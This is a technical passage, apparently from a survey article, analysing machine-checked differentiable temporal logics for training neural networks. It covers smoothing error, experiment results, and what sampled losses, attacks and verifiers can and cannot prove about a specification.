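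Another theorem shows that, for every γ above 0, a second function gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the trace. This function applies the chain rule at every operator and every time step, so a programmer writing it by hand could easily make a mistake. Chevallier and colleagues also prove that "and" and "or" are commutative and associative at every γ, but idempotent only in the limit as γ approaches 0.

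These theorems do not involve a neural network. A trace is a table of numbers, and the theorems hold whether a network, a person or a random-number generator produced it. They do not establish whether gradient descent will reach a low loss, or what paths a trained network would produce from other inputs. Even for a single path, the formula covers only the sampled points, so a path can satisfy it by jumping across the disc between two samples.

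The code that turns a path into a trace is also outside the proof. For the disc, this code computes the distance from each point to the centre. If a programmer typed in the wrong centre, every theorem would still hold and the robot would avoid the wrong place.

Soundness also barely constrains the loss of a false formula, except that it must not tend to 0. For instance, the definition of the loss for "eventually" ends with a 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1. If every sample is more than 1 unit from the target, the loss stays close to 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes.

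Strict comparisons have a worse problem. Suppose a number must be less than 0, and γ = 0.005. If the number is 0.05, the loss is about 0.05 and the gradient pushes the number down. But the "not equal" term rises to 1 at the boundary, so the loss has a local minimum at about 0.016, where the requirement still fails. Between 0 and 0.016, the gradient pushes the number back up. This calculation uses only the definitions in the table. It is consistent with both theorems, because the loss has the right limit and the derivative is the correct derivative of that loss. The velocity demonstration that ended in a local minimum used strict limits, although Chevallier and colleagues do not attribute the result to those limits.

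### Generating the code

Isabelle's code generator uses a small set of trusted rules to translate the definitions into OCaml, a programming language close to Isabelle's own notation. PyTorch, the deep-learning library that runs the training, calls the generated loss function to evaluate a path and the generated derivative to compute the gradient, so no one has to rewrite either function in Python. But the generator replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers, so the theorems apply to the program only if rounding errors are harmless.

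A definition that suits a proof may run slowly or fail on a computer. Isabelle therefore lets users supply a second definition for code generation, provided they prove it equal to the first. Chevallier and colleagues do this for smax because e^(a/γ) can exceed the largest number a computer can store. At γ = 0.005, this happens once a passes about 3.5. When a is less than b, their replacement is:

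smax(a, b) = a + γ ln(1 + e^((b − a)/γ))

As printed, this formula factors out the smaller number, whereas the standard remedy factors out the larger. A gap of more than about 3.5 between a and b therefore still causes an overflow. The replacement fails even for a = −4 and b = 0, where the original formula works. Isabelle accepts the replacement because the two formulas are equal for real numbers. The experiments use a region about 1 unit wide, so they should never reach such values.

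### The smoothing error

The soundness theorem describes a limit, but training uses a fixed γ. The error at that γ is easy to bound. Let m be the largest of n numbers a₁, …, aₙ. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n times that term:

e^(m/γ) ≤ e^(a₁/γ) + … + e^(aₙ/γ) ≤ n · e^(m/γ)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by γ gives:

m ≤ smax(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ m + γ ln n

Chevallier and colleagues used γ = 0.005 and 100 time steps. The figures below come from putting these values into their definitions; the paper does not report these figures.

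Take "always stay outside the disc", and let dₜ be the distance from the centre at step t. Each step contributes two terms to the sum of exponentials, and the 0 at the end contributes one more:

loss = γ ln(101 + the sum over all steps of e^((0.1 − dₜ)/γ))

If the path stays far from the disc, the sum over the steps is close to zero and the loss is 0.005 × ln 101 = 0.0231. A path with no violation can't have a lower loss. Its highest possible loss is 0.005 × ln 201 = 0.0265, which occurs when every sample lies exactly on the rim.

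The reported loss for this task is 0.0263, which requires the sum over the steps to be about 91. One sample 0.0226 inside the disc, more than a fifth of the way from the rim to the centre, would be enough even if all the others were far away. A path with no violation could also score 0.0263, but only if about 91 of its 100 samples lay on the rim. The path starts at the origin, 0.47 from the rim, so a small violation seems more likely.

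For this formula, a low enough loss proves that the samples satisfy it. Any sample inside the disc adds more than 1 to the sum, so a loss below 0.005 × ln 102 = 0.02312 rules out a violation. But the lowest possible loss is 0.02308, so the range of losses that rule out a violation is very narrow.

"Eventually reach the point" has no such threshold. If dₜ is now the distance from the target, and the negligible contribution of the final 1 is left out, the loss is:

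loss = −γ ln(the sum over all steps of 1/(1 + e^(dₜ/γ)))

At γ = 0.005, a path with one sample exactly on the target and the rest far away has a loss of 0.005 × ln 2 = 0.0035. A path with nine samples 0.01 from the target never reaches it but scores better, with a loss of −0.00035. Reducing γ to 0.001 corrects the order, giving the first path a loss of 0.0007 and the second 0.0078. However, Chevallier and colleagues tried values from 0.5 down to 0.001 on their most complicated task, and 0.005 was the lowest that gave stable results.

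### The five experiments

In the experiments, a network learns to imitate a demonstrated curve of 100 points. It outputs the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that moves a point towards its goal like a damped spring while a learned force bends the path. The total loss is the average squared distance from the demonstration plus the logical loss, weighted equally. Training runs for 500 passes through the data.

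The last column of the table, also calculated from the definitions, gives an upper limit on the logical loss of any path whose samples satisfy the formula.

| Task | Requirement | Imitation loss | Logical loss | Upper limit if satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Stay outside a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4) | 0.0681 | 0.0263 | 0.0265 |
| Patrol | Reach (0.2, 0.4) and (0.85, 0.6) | 0.0694 | 0.0448 | 0.0069 |
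| Until | Keep y at or below 0.4 until x is at least 0.6 | 0.0688 | 0.0193 | 0.0265 |
| Compound | Stay outside a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), reach (0.7, 0.5) and keep y at or below 0.8 | 0.0807 | 0.0284 | 0.0300 |
| Loop | Reach (0.4, 0.8) and later (0.2, 0.6) | 0.0800 | 0.0486 | 0.0069 |

Without a logical loss, the imitation loss was 0.0587. Every requirement therefore pulled the path away from the demonstration, as one would expect.

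Chevallier and colleagues write that, judging by the plots, the paths satisfy the constraints in most of the experiments, and that slight violations may occur because the two losses compete. The numbers for Patrol and Loop suggest larger violations. A loss of 0.0448 on Patrol means that one of the two targets had no sample closer than 0.041. For Loop, no sample within 0.045 of the first target came before one within 0.045 of the second. If the published figures are averages over several paths, at least one path must have missed by this much. A robot need not reach a point exactly, but these distances are over 40% of the radius of the disc in the Avoid task.

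The other three losses are compatible with success but do not prove it. In the 2022 experiments, Chevallier and Whyte reported an average loss of 0.0291 on Compound, which is below the limit for a satisfying path, yet their plot showed the path entering the disc and falling short of the target. When they gave the logical loss four times the weight, the loss fell to 0.0269 and the path avoided the disc. Their Patrol result was much better than the later one: training with the logical loss reduced the loss from 0.1238 to 0.0049, and the plotted path reached both points.

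The Loop formula also allows paths that never visit the second target. It requires the path to reach the first target and then, from the weak next step, eventually reach the second. But weak next is true at the last step, so a path that ends at the first target satisfies the formula. Strong next would exclude such paths. The soundness theorem holds for both versions because it concerns the formula as written.

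The theorems give strong confidence that the loss and its gradient match their definitions. They don't justify the 2025 paper's conclusion that the method gives "strong confidence that the learning agent will behave as specified". They are still useful when training fails. If a path misses its target, a developer can largely rule out a mistranslated formula and check the optimiser, the weight of the logical loss or γ instead.

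### Other machine-checked logics

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to signal temporal logic, whose operators have time windows, as in "at some point between 5 and 10 seconds from now". The samples may be unevenly spaced. As the program moves from one sample to the next, it shifts the window by the time that has passed. Isabelle again generates the code for the robustness measure and its derivative.

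Positive robustness stands for true here, so the soundness theorem instead uses the sign of the robustness's limit as γ tends to 0. The formula is true if the limit is positive and false if it is negative. If the limit is 0, the theorem doesn't determine whether the formula is true.

This last case is more common than it may seem. The published definition of "always" combines the robustness at each sample with the start of the window, using a smooth maximum. Suppose the window starts now, and the requirement fails by 5 at the first sample but holds comfortably afterwards. Traditional robustness would be −5. GradSTL takes the maximum of 0 and −5, so its value tends to 0, and the first sample gets almost no gradient. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't establish whether the path meets the requirement, even though the path clearly violates it.

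The case study is a simulated medical robot with 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It must spend five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, avoid the furniture and obey a speed limit. The optimiser directly adjusted the fifty samples of the path for 500 steps, and the final path satisfied the constraint. There was no network, so the result demonstrates path planning with a verified loss rather than learning that generalises to new situations.

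Affeldt and colleagues use Rocq (formerly Coq) to compare logics. They encode DL2, Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic and four fuzzy logics in one language, whose type system rejects formulas that a given logic can't express. Their earlier conference paper, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), defines soundness separately for the two truth values. A formula with the value for "true" must be true in ordinary logic, and a formula with the value for "false" must be false. This definition doesn't cover intermediate values, such as a fuzzy truth value of 0.6.

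The 2026 work also gives proof rules for DL2 and for the limiting case of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, and proves them sound. To prove shadow-lifting, Affeldt and colleagues had to add L'Hôpital's rule, a method for evaluating limits of the form 0/0, to Rocq's mathematical library. Their proofs that some logics lack shadow-lifting are still on paper. These results make it possible to compare the logics more reliably, but do not show which will train a network best.

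### What a loss value means

Capucci and colleagues argue that a theorem about a loss of exactly 0 is of little use, because in practice the loss never reaches 0. They are criticising DL2, but for a single input the objection is too strong, because DL2's loss does reach 0 when the formula is true. It applies better to the Isabelle loss, which is at least 0.0231 for a path that avoids the disc perfectly. More generally, they object that such a theorem does not explain why reducing the loss from, say, 0.5 to 0.2 should count as progress.

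They respond by replacing the yes-or-no notion of satisfaction with a number. They define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula at one input as e^(−loss), so a loss of 0 gives 1 and a loss of 0.5 gives 0.61. Their adequacy theorem states that this number equals the formula's provability in QLL at every hardness p. A formula's provability is the highest validity of any of its proofs. A proof's validity is calculated by giving each axiom a value, based on the network's outputs and the correct label at that input, and combining these values according to QLL's rules of proof.

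The theorem gives every loss value a logical meaning, and a lower loss always means a higher degree of satisfaction. But part of this is true by definition, and the degree does not determine whether the original requirement holds. For the two outputs of 0.9 that QLL wrongly counts as a violation at p = 5, the degree of satisfaction is 0.96. Capucci and colleagues think a yes-or-no verdict is often the wrong aim, because two almost identical networks can fall on opposite sides of it. That is reasonable for measuring progress in training, but a safety proof usually needs the verdict. For example, the proof that the simulated car stays on the road assumes that the steering inequality holds, so a degree of 0.96 would not be enough.

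Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous bound linking the value of QLL's loss to satisfaction of the original specification. They note that such a bound would be valuable because verification takes far more computation than evaluating a loss.

For a single input, a bound on the smoothing error makes it possible to tell from the loss whether a formula is true, unless the loss is too close to zero. Suppose the formula combines n comparisons with "and" and "or". Each smooth connective adds a limited error and does not amplify the errors in its parts, so by induction the loss differs from its exact value by at most (ln n)/p, where p controls the sharpness of the smoothing. The formula is true at that input if the loss is below −(ln n)/p and false if it is above (ln n)/p. If the formula uses only "and", a loss of zero or less is enough to prove it true, because the smooth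 maximum is never below the exact one.

The quantifier "for all x" is harder to handle. The adequacy theorem covers only formulas without quantifiers over continuous inputs, and Capucci and colleagues leave the search for the worst input to an attack. If the attack misses that input, the loss it returns is too low, and neither the adequacy theorem nor the smoothing bound limits the size of this error. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that a bound for the whole region will require a version of QLL with quantifiers, which Capucci and colleagues name as their next step.

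## Low loss at sampled points and a property that holds everywhere

Training evaluates a logical loss at a finite number of inputs, but a specification usually covers infinitely many. A developer who asks whether a trained network meets its specification may have any of four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What follows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss over the samples is low | The network does well on these samples overall | Some of the samples violate the specification |
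| None of N independent random samples violates it | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/N of random inputs violate it | Counterexamples exist |
| An attack finds no counterexample | This attack failed with these settings | Counterexamples exist and may be common |
| A sound verifier returns a proof | No input in the region violates the specification | The network misbehaves outside the region |

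A low average loss is weak evidence that the specification holds, because the average can be low even when some samples violate it. If 99 samples have a QLL loss of −1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is −0.94, even though one sample clearly violates the specification. DL2's loss is never negative, so other samples can't offset a violation, but averaging still dilutes it. A single violation with a loss of 1 among 100 samples gives an average of 0.01.

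### A path that jumps over the disc

A loss of zero at every sample does not rule out an obvious violation between samples. Chevallier and colleagues report that when their fifty-point path only has to avoid the disc, the path speeds up and crosses the disc within a single time step. No sample lies inside the disc, so the exact loss for avoiding it is zero and the trace satisfies the formula, but a robot following the path would drive through the disc.

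The disc is 0.2 wide, and evenly spaced points on the straight line are about 0.029 apart, so one step about seven times the usual length is enough to jump across the disc. Chevallier and colleagues therefore added a speed limit of 0.15 and an acceleration limit of 0.02. The path then went around the disc in a wide, shallow arc.

The speed limit rules out a jump through the centre but not every shortcut. A straight step of length 0.15 with both ends on the rim passes within 0.066 of the centre. A stricter specification can prevent this by keeping the samples farther out. If every sample is at least 0.125 from the centre and the path is straight between samples, the path never comes closer than √(0.125² − 0.075²) = 0.1. If the path may curve, the samples must stay at least 0.175 away, because a robot at the speed limit could move 0.075 towards the centre and back between two samples.

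### What random samples can establish

Suppose a random input violates the specification with probability r. Then N independent samples all satisfy it with probability (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 samples without a violation, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is below 0.3%.

The bound applies only if the samples were not used in training, since a network may do well on its training inputs and worse elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out counterexamples. Suppose a network with five inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, fails inside a cube that covers 1% of the range of each input. The cube fills 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ of the input space. A million uniform random samples would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 billion samples.

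Even such a small region may matter, because real inputs aren't uniform and something may steer the system towards the region that random sampling misses. If the inputs in use were uniform and independent, a system that processes ten inputs per second would fail about once in 32 years, which might not matter, although a fleet of a thousand would have a failure about every twelve days.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example with simulators written as ordinary program code. A planner chooses a cart's actions using a simulator that omits a wall. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs touched it, so a test with 1,000 random runs would miss it 9% of the time. But the planner looks for the highest reward, which lies beyond the wall, so it drove the cart into the wall in every episode and lost almost all the reward that a planner with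 a correct simulator could earn. For sufficiently smooth models, the sampling test could rule out an error of this size in part of the input space, but only 1.9% of the planner's queries were in that part.

Some tools make the statistical claim explicit. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates what share of a network's possible internal states leads to unwanted behaviour. About 20,700 queries give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true share, with 99.9% confidence. An estimate of zero would therefore still allow violations in up to 5% of those states.

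*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to narrow the ranges that bound propagation computes inside the network, which tightens the bounds on the output. The method can provide safety information on competition problems that ordinary verifiers leave unresolved, but its bounds hold only at a stated confidence level.

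A third method, from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), computes a range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a probability distribution over its inputs. The range is guaranteed, not estimated with statistical confidence. If it were 0.999 to 1, counterexamples might or might not exist. If it were 0.990 to 0.995, they would have to exist, even though the network would be safe on at least 99% of inputs.

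### What turns samples into a proof

Samples can prove a property if something limits how much the output can change between them. For the path, this was the speed limit. For a network, it is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing the input by a distance δ never changes the output by more than Lδ. Distance here means the largest change in any single coordinate of the input.

Let g(x) be the margin by which the specification holds at x, with negative values for violations, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for g. Now lay a grid over the region so that no input is farther than h/2 from a grid point, where h is the spacing. If g is at least m at every grid point, then for every x in the region:

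g(x) ≥ m − L · h/2

This proves the property if h is less than 2m/L. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a 2022 survey of neural networks that certify the safety or stability of controllers, describes this kind of check. According to the survey, the check works for any constraint with a Lipschitz constant and gives a deterministic guarantee, but it does little to guide training because it is done after training.

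The grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, L is 10 and the margin m is 0.1. The spacing must then be below 0.02, which requires 51 points per input. Two inputs need 2,601 grid points, and five need about 345 million, which is still feasible for a small network. A picture with 784 pixels would need 51^784, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

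Restricting the region to a small ε-ball helps only if one evaluation at the centre is enough to prove the property. With the same L and m, it is enough for ε = 0.005, because g can't fall below 0.1 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, but not for ε = 0.2. If the margin is no larger at other points, no single evaluation can then prove the property at two corners of the cube, so the proof needs at least one evaluation per corner, which is 2^784 evaluations in 784 dimensions.

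A Lipschitz constant also sets a minimum size for a violation. If g is −0.05 at some input and L is 10, g is negative at every input closer than 0.005. Away from the edges of the input space, the violation therefore fills a cube at least 0.01 wide. With five inputs, this is again 10⁻¹⁰ of the space. Aguilar Martín proves a similar result for two models that disagree at a point, with a minimum volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Without a finite Lipschitz constant there is no minimum, so an error at the wall that stops the cart instantly could occupy an arbitrarily small region.

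In classification, the one-point proof has a simple form. If no score changes by more than L times the change in the input, the highest score can fall by Lδ while the runner-up rises by Lδ. The predicted class therefore stays the same as long as:

δ < (highest score − second-highest score) / (2L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for other ways of measuring distance. The calculation needs only one run of the network, but L must be known. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. If ten layers can each stretch some inputs threefold, the product is 59,049, even if no input is stretched that much by all ten. With this L, a gap of 1 between the top two scores would guarantee a radius of only 0.0000085. Brau and colleagues therefore concentrate on networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1,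 so that the product is also at most 1.

### How an attack searches

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which DL2 also uses during training. With the weights fixed, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the logical loss with respect to each input.
3. Move each input by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
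4. If an input has left its permitted range, return it to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then restart from another random point.

Despite its name, the method climbs here, because the attack searches for the highest loss. It can get stuck at a local maximum, just as training can get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the specification fails only at the top of one narrow peak in the loss, which the attack can reach from 10% of starting points. The attack misses that peak 81% of the time with two random starts, and 4% of the time with thirty.

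The 3/N bound on violations does not apply to a failed attack, because the points the attack visits are not independent random samples. If the starting points are independent, thirty failed starts do show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of starting points lead this attack to a counterexample. This does not bound the number of counterexamples.

Attacks are nevertheless far better than random sampling at finding violations. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a digit classifier without a logical loss. They required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most 0.3. The requirement held at 85.64% of random samples, but an attack with 20 steps and 30 restarts found violations for all but 0.49% of the images. After training with the logical loss DL2, the requirement held at 98.08%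 of random samples, and the attack found no violation for 92.38% of the images. Prediction accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%.

Their second test used a controller for a gliding drone, with six inputs and one output that shifts the drone's centre of mass. One requirement limits how quickly the output may change as the inputs change. After training with DL2, the network met this requirement at every random sample, but the attack found counterexamples in 28% of cases. These results are compatible because random samples can miss violations that an attack finds. All the reported percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test cases with one random sample each. If so, a perfect score only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of random samples would violate the requirement.

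### Attacks compared with proofs

The 2026 experiments with QLL compared random samples, attacks and a verifier on the same networks. They used small networks because verification scales poorly. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

In the main test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the score of the correct class had to remain the highest when no pixel changed by more than 0.2. Each logic was used to train five networks from different random starts. The search for counterexamples used AutoPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, with 20 steps and 2 restarts. The search ran once with a loss from the logic used in training and once with QLL's loss. The verifier then had 30 seconds for each image in a random subset of the test images.

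The table gives average percentages. "Temporal robustness" is the version with Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Random samples that satisfy the property | Own attack fails | QLL attack fails | Verified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
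| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Temporal robustness | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

Judged by their own attacks, the Gödel networks look much more robust than the QLL networks, at 94.7% against 67.7%. But the verifier proved the property for none of the tested images with Gödel logic and for 46.0% with QLL. The QLL average comes from training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points.

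If the attack fails on an image that the verifier does not verify, either the attack missed a counterexample or the property holds but the verifier ran out of time. Let A be the share of images on which the attack fails, V the share verified and U the share unknown. The share of images on which the attack missed a counterexample is between A − V − U and A − V. For MNIST, these limits are approximate because the attack and the verifier did not use the same set of images.

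For Gödel logic, the limits are 94.3% and 94.7%, so a weak attack explains almost the whole gap. The attack found counterexamples on 5.3% of images, little better than random sampling, in which 4.7% of samples were violations. The other fuzzy logics show the same pattern. For DL2, switching to QLL's attack closes 47 percentage points of the 60-point gap between the original attack and the verifier.

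For QLL, the remaining gap is 21.7 points and the verifier left 30.0% of cases undecided, so timeouts could account for the whole gap. The property probably holds for between 46% and 68% of the images. With the tolerance halved to 0.1, the verifier proved the property for 88.2% and left only 0.8% undecided.

A weak attack also affects training, because the network is then seldom trained on its worst cases. More generally, Brau and colleagues note that the attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

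The QLL attack also misses some violations of other specifications in the same experiments. "Strong robustness" requires the correct class's score to stay above a fixed threshold. The clothing rule requires a garment to score higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The two dice rules concern photographs of a die with three visible faces. One forbids the network from reporting both of two opposite faces, and the other requires it to report exactly one of them. The last column gives A − V − U for the QLL attack, or zero where this is negative.

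| Specification | Training | Own attack fails | QLL attack fails | Verified | Unknown | Missed by QLL attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 9.3 |
| | Temporal robustness | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Clothing or footwear, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 0 |
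| | Temporal robustness | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 0 |
| | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Not both opposite faces, dice | DL2 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 47.1 |
| | Temporal robustness | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 | 23.0 |
| | QLL | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Exactly one opposite face, dice | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 24.4 |
| | Temporal robustness | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
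| | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 29.1 |

On the first dice rule, the attack found no counterexample for 95.3% of images on the QLL networks, but the property held for at most 72.1%. Timeouts explain little of this gap, because the verifier settled nearly every case. The attack missed real counterexamples on roughly a quarter of the images, even though it used 30 steps and 3 restarts. The dice set has only 68 test images, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

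Training with the fuzzy logics hardly changed how often the verifier could prove this rule. It proved the rule for 11.8% to 12.9% of images, compared with 12.4% for networks trained without a logical loss. Yet attacks based on the same logics failed on at least 95% of images.

In the experiments, the fuzzy logics did not turn a low loss into good verification results. Capucci and colleagues say the same of all the most popular differentiable logics, but that is too broad, because temporal robustness did as well as QLL on strong robustness and slightly better on the first dice rule.

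### Proofs around sampled images

The verification scores also depend on a sample. Each proof covers every input in the ε-ball around one test image, but the score is the share of test images with such a proof. If the verifier succeeded on all of 100 randomly chosen images, its failure rate on new ones could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/N bound.

The balls cover very little of the space of possible pictures. At ε = 0.2, each pixel can vary over at most 0.4 of its range, so one ball fills at most 0.4^784 of that space, or about 10⁻³¹². Volume exaggerates the problem, since most of the space is meaningless noise, but new pictures of digits will usually fall outside the balls too. Moving a digit one pixel to the side switches some pixels between black and white, causing changes of up to 1 when a ball allows at most 0.2.

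A developer could run the verifier again on each new picture, but pictures met in use come without correct labels, so the proof can only show that nearby pictures receive the same prediction. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about a picture may remain wrong throughout the guaranteed region.

This limitation applies to local robustness, not to verification in general. The steering property of the simulated car covers every pair of sensor readings in a fixed range. Flinkow and colleagues describe a similar ACAS Xu requirement for an aircraft that is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. The requirement applies to all such encounters, whether or not they resemble any recorded one. These specifications are possible because distance and speed are direct inputs to the network. No comparable range of pixel values describes all pictures of a handwritten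 3.

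## Local minima and other reasons why training misses the specification

Training can also fail at the inputs on which it evaluates the logical loss. The loss stops falling while the network still violates its specification. At least four different failures look like this, and they need different remedies, but papers often attribute the problem to a local minimum.

None of these training problems affects the truth of a later proof, because a verifier examines only the finished weights. A network in a local minimum can still satisfy its specification. If a loss of zero or less means the specification holds, a local minimum at −0.1 satisfies it, even when another minimum reaches −0.5.

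### Four failures in one variable

True local minima are common with "or". Suppose training can change only one number, x, and the loss is:

min((x − 1)² + 0.3, (x + 1)²)

The specification allows x to be near 1 or near −1, but the option near 1 can never be fully met. At x = 0.5, the losses for the two options are 0.55 and 2.25. The overall loss is the smaller of the two, so gradient steps from there lead to x = 1, where the loss stays at 0.3. The loss would be 0 at x = −1, but to get there x would have to cross a peak of 1.16 at x = 0.075. DL2 multiplies the two losses instead, but training from the same start still gets stuck, at about x = 0.82.

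Pries, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization*, trace much of the difficulty of planning with temporal logic to choices such as which side of each obstacle a robot should pass, which goals it should visit and when. These choices depend on one another, because a detour round one obstacle may leave too little time to reach a goal. When a path has to avoid a disc, the paths that pass above it lie in one valley and the paths that pass below it lie in another. A straight line through the centre is no closer to one than the other, which is why Chevallier and colleagues add a little random noise to the starting path.

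Training can also reach the lowest point of the whole loss and still violate the specification, because the loss adds two aims together. Let the data favour x = 0, with a prediction loss of x², while the specification requires x ≥ 1. With a weight η on the logical loss, the total is:

x² + η · max(0, 1 − x)

Between 0 and 1 the slope is 2x − η, so with η = 1 training settles at x = 0.5. This is the global minimum, where the total is 0.75, compared with 1 at x = 1. If η is 2 or more, the minimum lies at x = 1 and the specification holds.

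The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. With a squared penalty, η · max(0, 1 − x)², the minimum is at η/(1 + η), which is below 1 for every η. The smooth maximum in the Isabelle loss rounds off the corner at x = 1 and halves the slope there, so the weight must be at least 4 instead of 2.

On a plateau, the gradient is zero even though the specification fails. For example, a loss that is 1 when x < 1 and 0 when x ≥ 1 has zero gradient at x = 0. To address this problem, Matheu, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks*, replace the formula's verdict with a probability. They add random noise to each quantity in the formula and calculate how likely the formula is to be true.

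That probability can be too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. With noise of scale 0.005, the probability that x = 0 counts as at least 1 is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero, as does its gradient. Matheu and colleagues therefore minimise the negative logarithm of the probability. Calculated without first computing the probability, this logarithmic loss is about 200 at x = 0 and has a slope of −200, so training can still change x.

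Finally, it may be impossible for any network of the given size to meet the specification. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, f(x) = wx, and must output at least 1 both at x = 1 and at x = −1. The two shortfalls are 1 − w and 1 + w, and the larger is 1 + |w|. Training finds the best weight, w = 0, but the network still misses by 1. Adding a constant, so that f(x) = wx + b, allows the network to meet the specification with w = 0 and b = 1.

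A bigger network does not always help. Suppose a robot's steering output must be at most −1 to pass an obstacle on the left, or at least 1 to pass it on the right. A robot that starts far to the left can only pass on the left, and one that starts far to the right can only pass on the right. As the starting position moves from left to right, the output therefore has to jump from −1 or less to 1 or more. Networks built from the usual units are continuous, whatever their size, so at some starting position the output is 0, which violates the specification.

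*Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) proposes handling such jumps with several controllers, so that switching from one to another produces the jump. The method sorts successful paths into clusters, trains a controller for each cluster, and trains a classifier to choose between the controllers.

A few experiments help to tell these cases apart. If different random starts end at different losses, there are probably several minima. If increasing the weight η reduces the violation, η was too small. Training a much larger network on the logical loss alone tests whether size was the limit. Failed runs can't show that no suitable network weights exist, so only a successful run is conclusive.

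Translating logic into arithmetic can also create a false optimum, as the strict comparison in the Isabelle loss does. Matheu and colleagues give another example, using a logic with three truth values: −1 for false, 0 for unknown and 1 for true. Their polynomial for "and" matches the truth table exactly at these values. When the first part has value x and the second is unknown, the polynomial is (x − x²)/2. This peaks at x = 0.5, so training to increase it stops halfway between unknown and true, and pushes x back if it goes further.

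### A path that must loop twice

Several of these problems occur together in an experiment by Chevallier and colleagues. A path in the plane must visit (0.4, 0.8), (0.2, 0.6), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2) in that order, which makes one loop at the upper left and another at the lower right. A nested formula fixes the whole order by requiring the path to eventually reach the first point, after that eventually reach the second, and so on. A looser, conjoined formula requires both that the path reach the first point and later the second, and that it reach the third and later the fourth. It doesn't fix the order between the two pairs, so it allows six orders instead of one.

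Chevallier and colleagues first tried both formulas, together with a speed limit, on a path stored as separate points and speeds. With the conjoined formula, the path could visit the points in an order that did not make the double loop. The nested formula produced the double loop, but under both formulas the path broke the speed limit between the first target and the last.

The wrong order comes from the specification rather than from a failure of training. The conjoined formula is looser than what the designers wanted, so a path that takes the four points in another permitted order still satisfies it. The broken speed limit is a real violation, and Chevallier and colleagues surmise that it comes from a local minimum. A single sample is enough to satisfy "eventually reach this point", so the gradient acts on individual points on the path. The path can then stay where a low loss for reaching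 the targets balances a higher loss for speed.

In practice, nearly all of the gradient goes to the samples closest to the target. At γ = 0.005, the value used in their network experiments, a sample that is 0.1 farther from the target than the nearest one receives about two billionths of the nearest one's gradient. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) addresses this with smooth operators that distribute the gradient over all the relevant moments.

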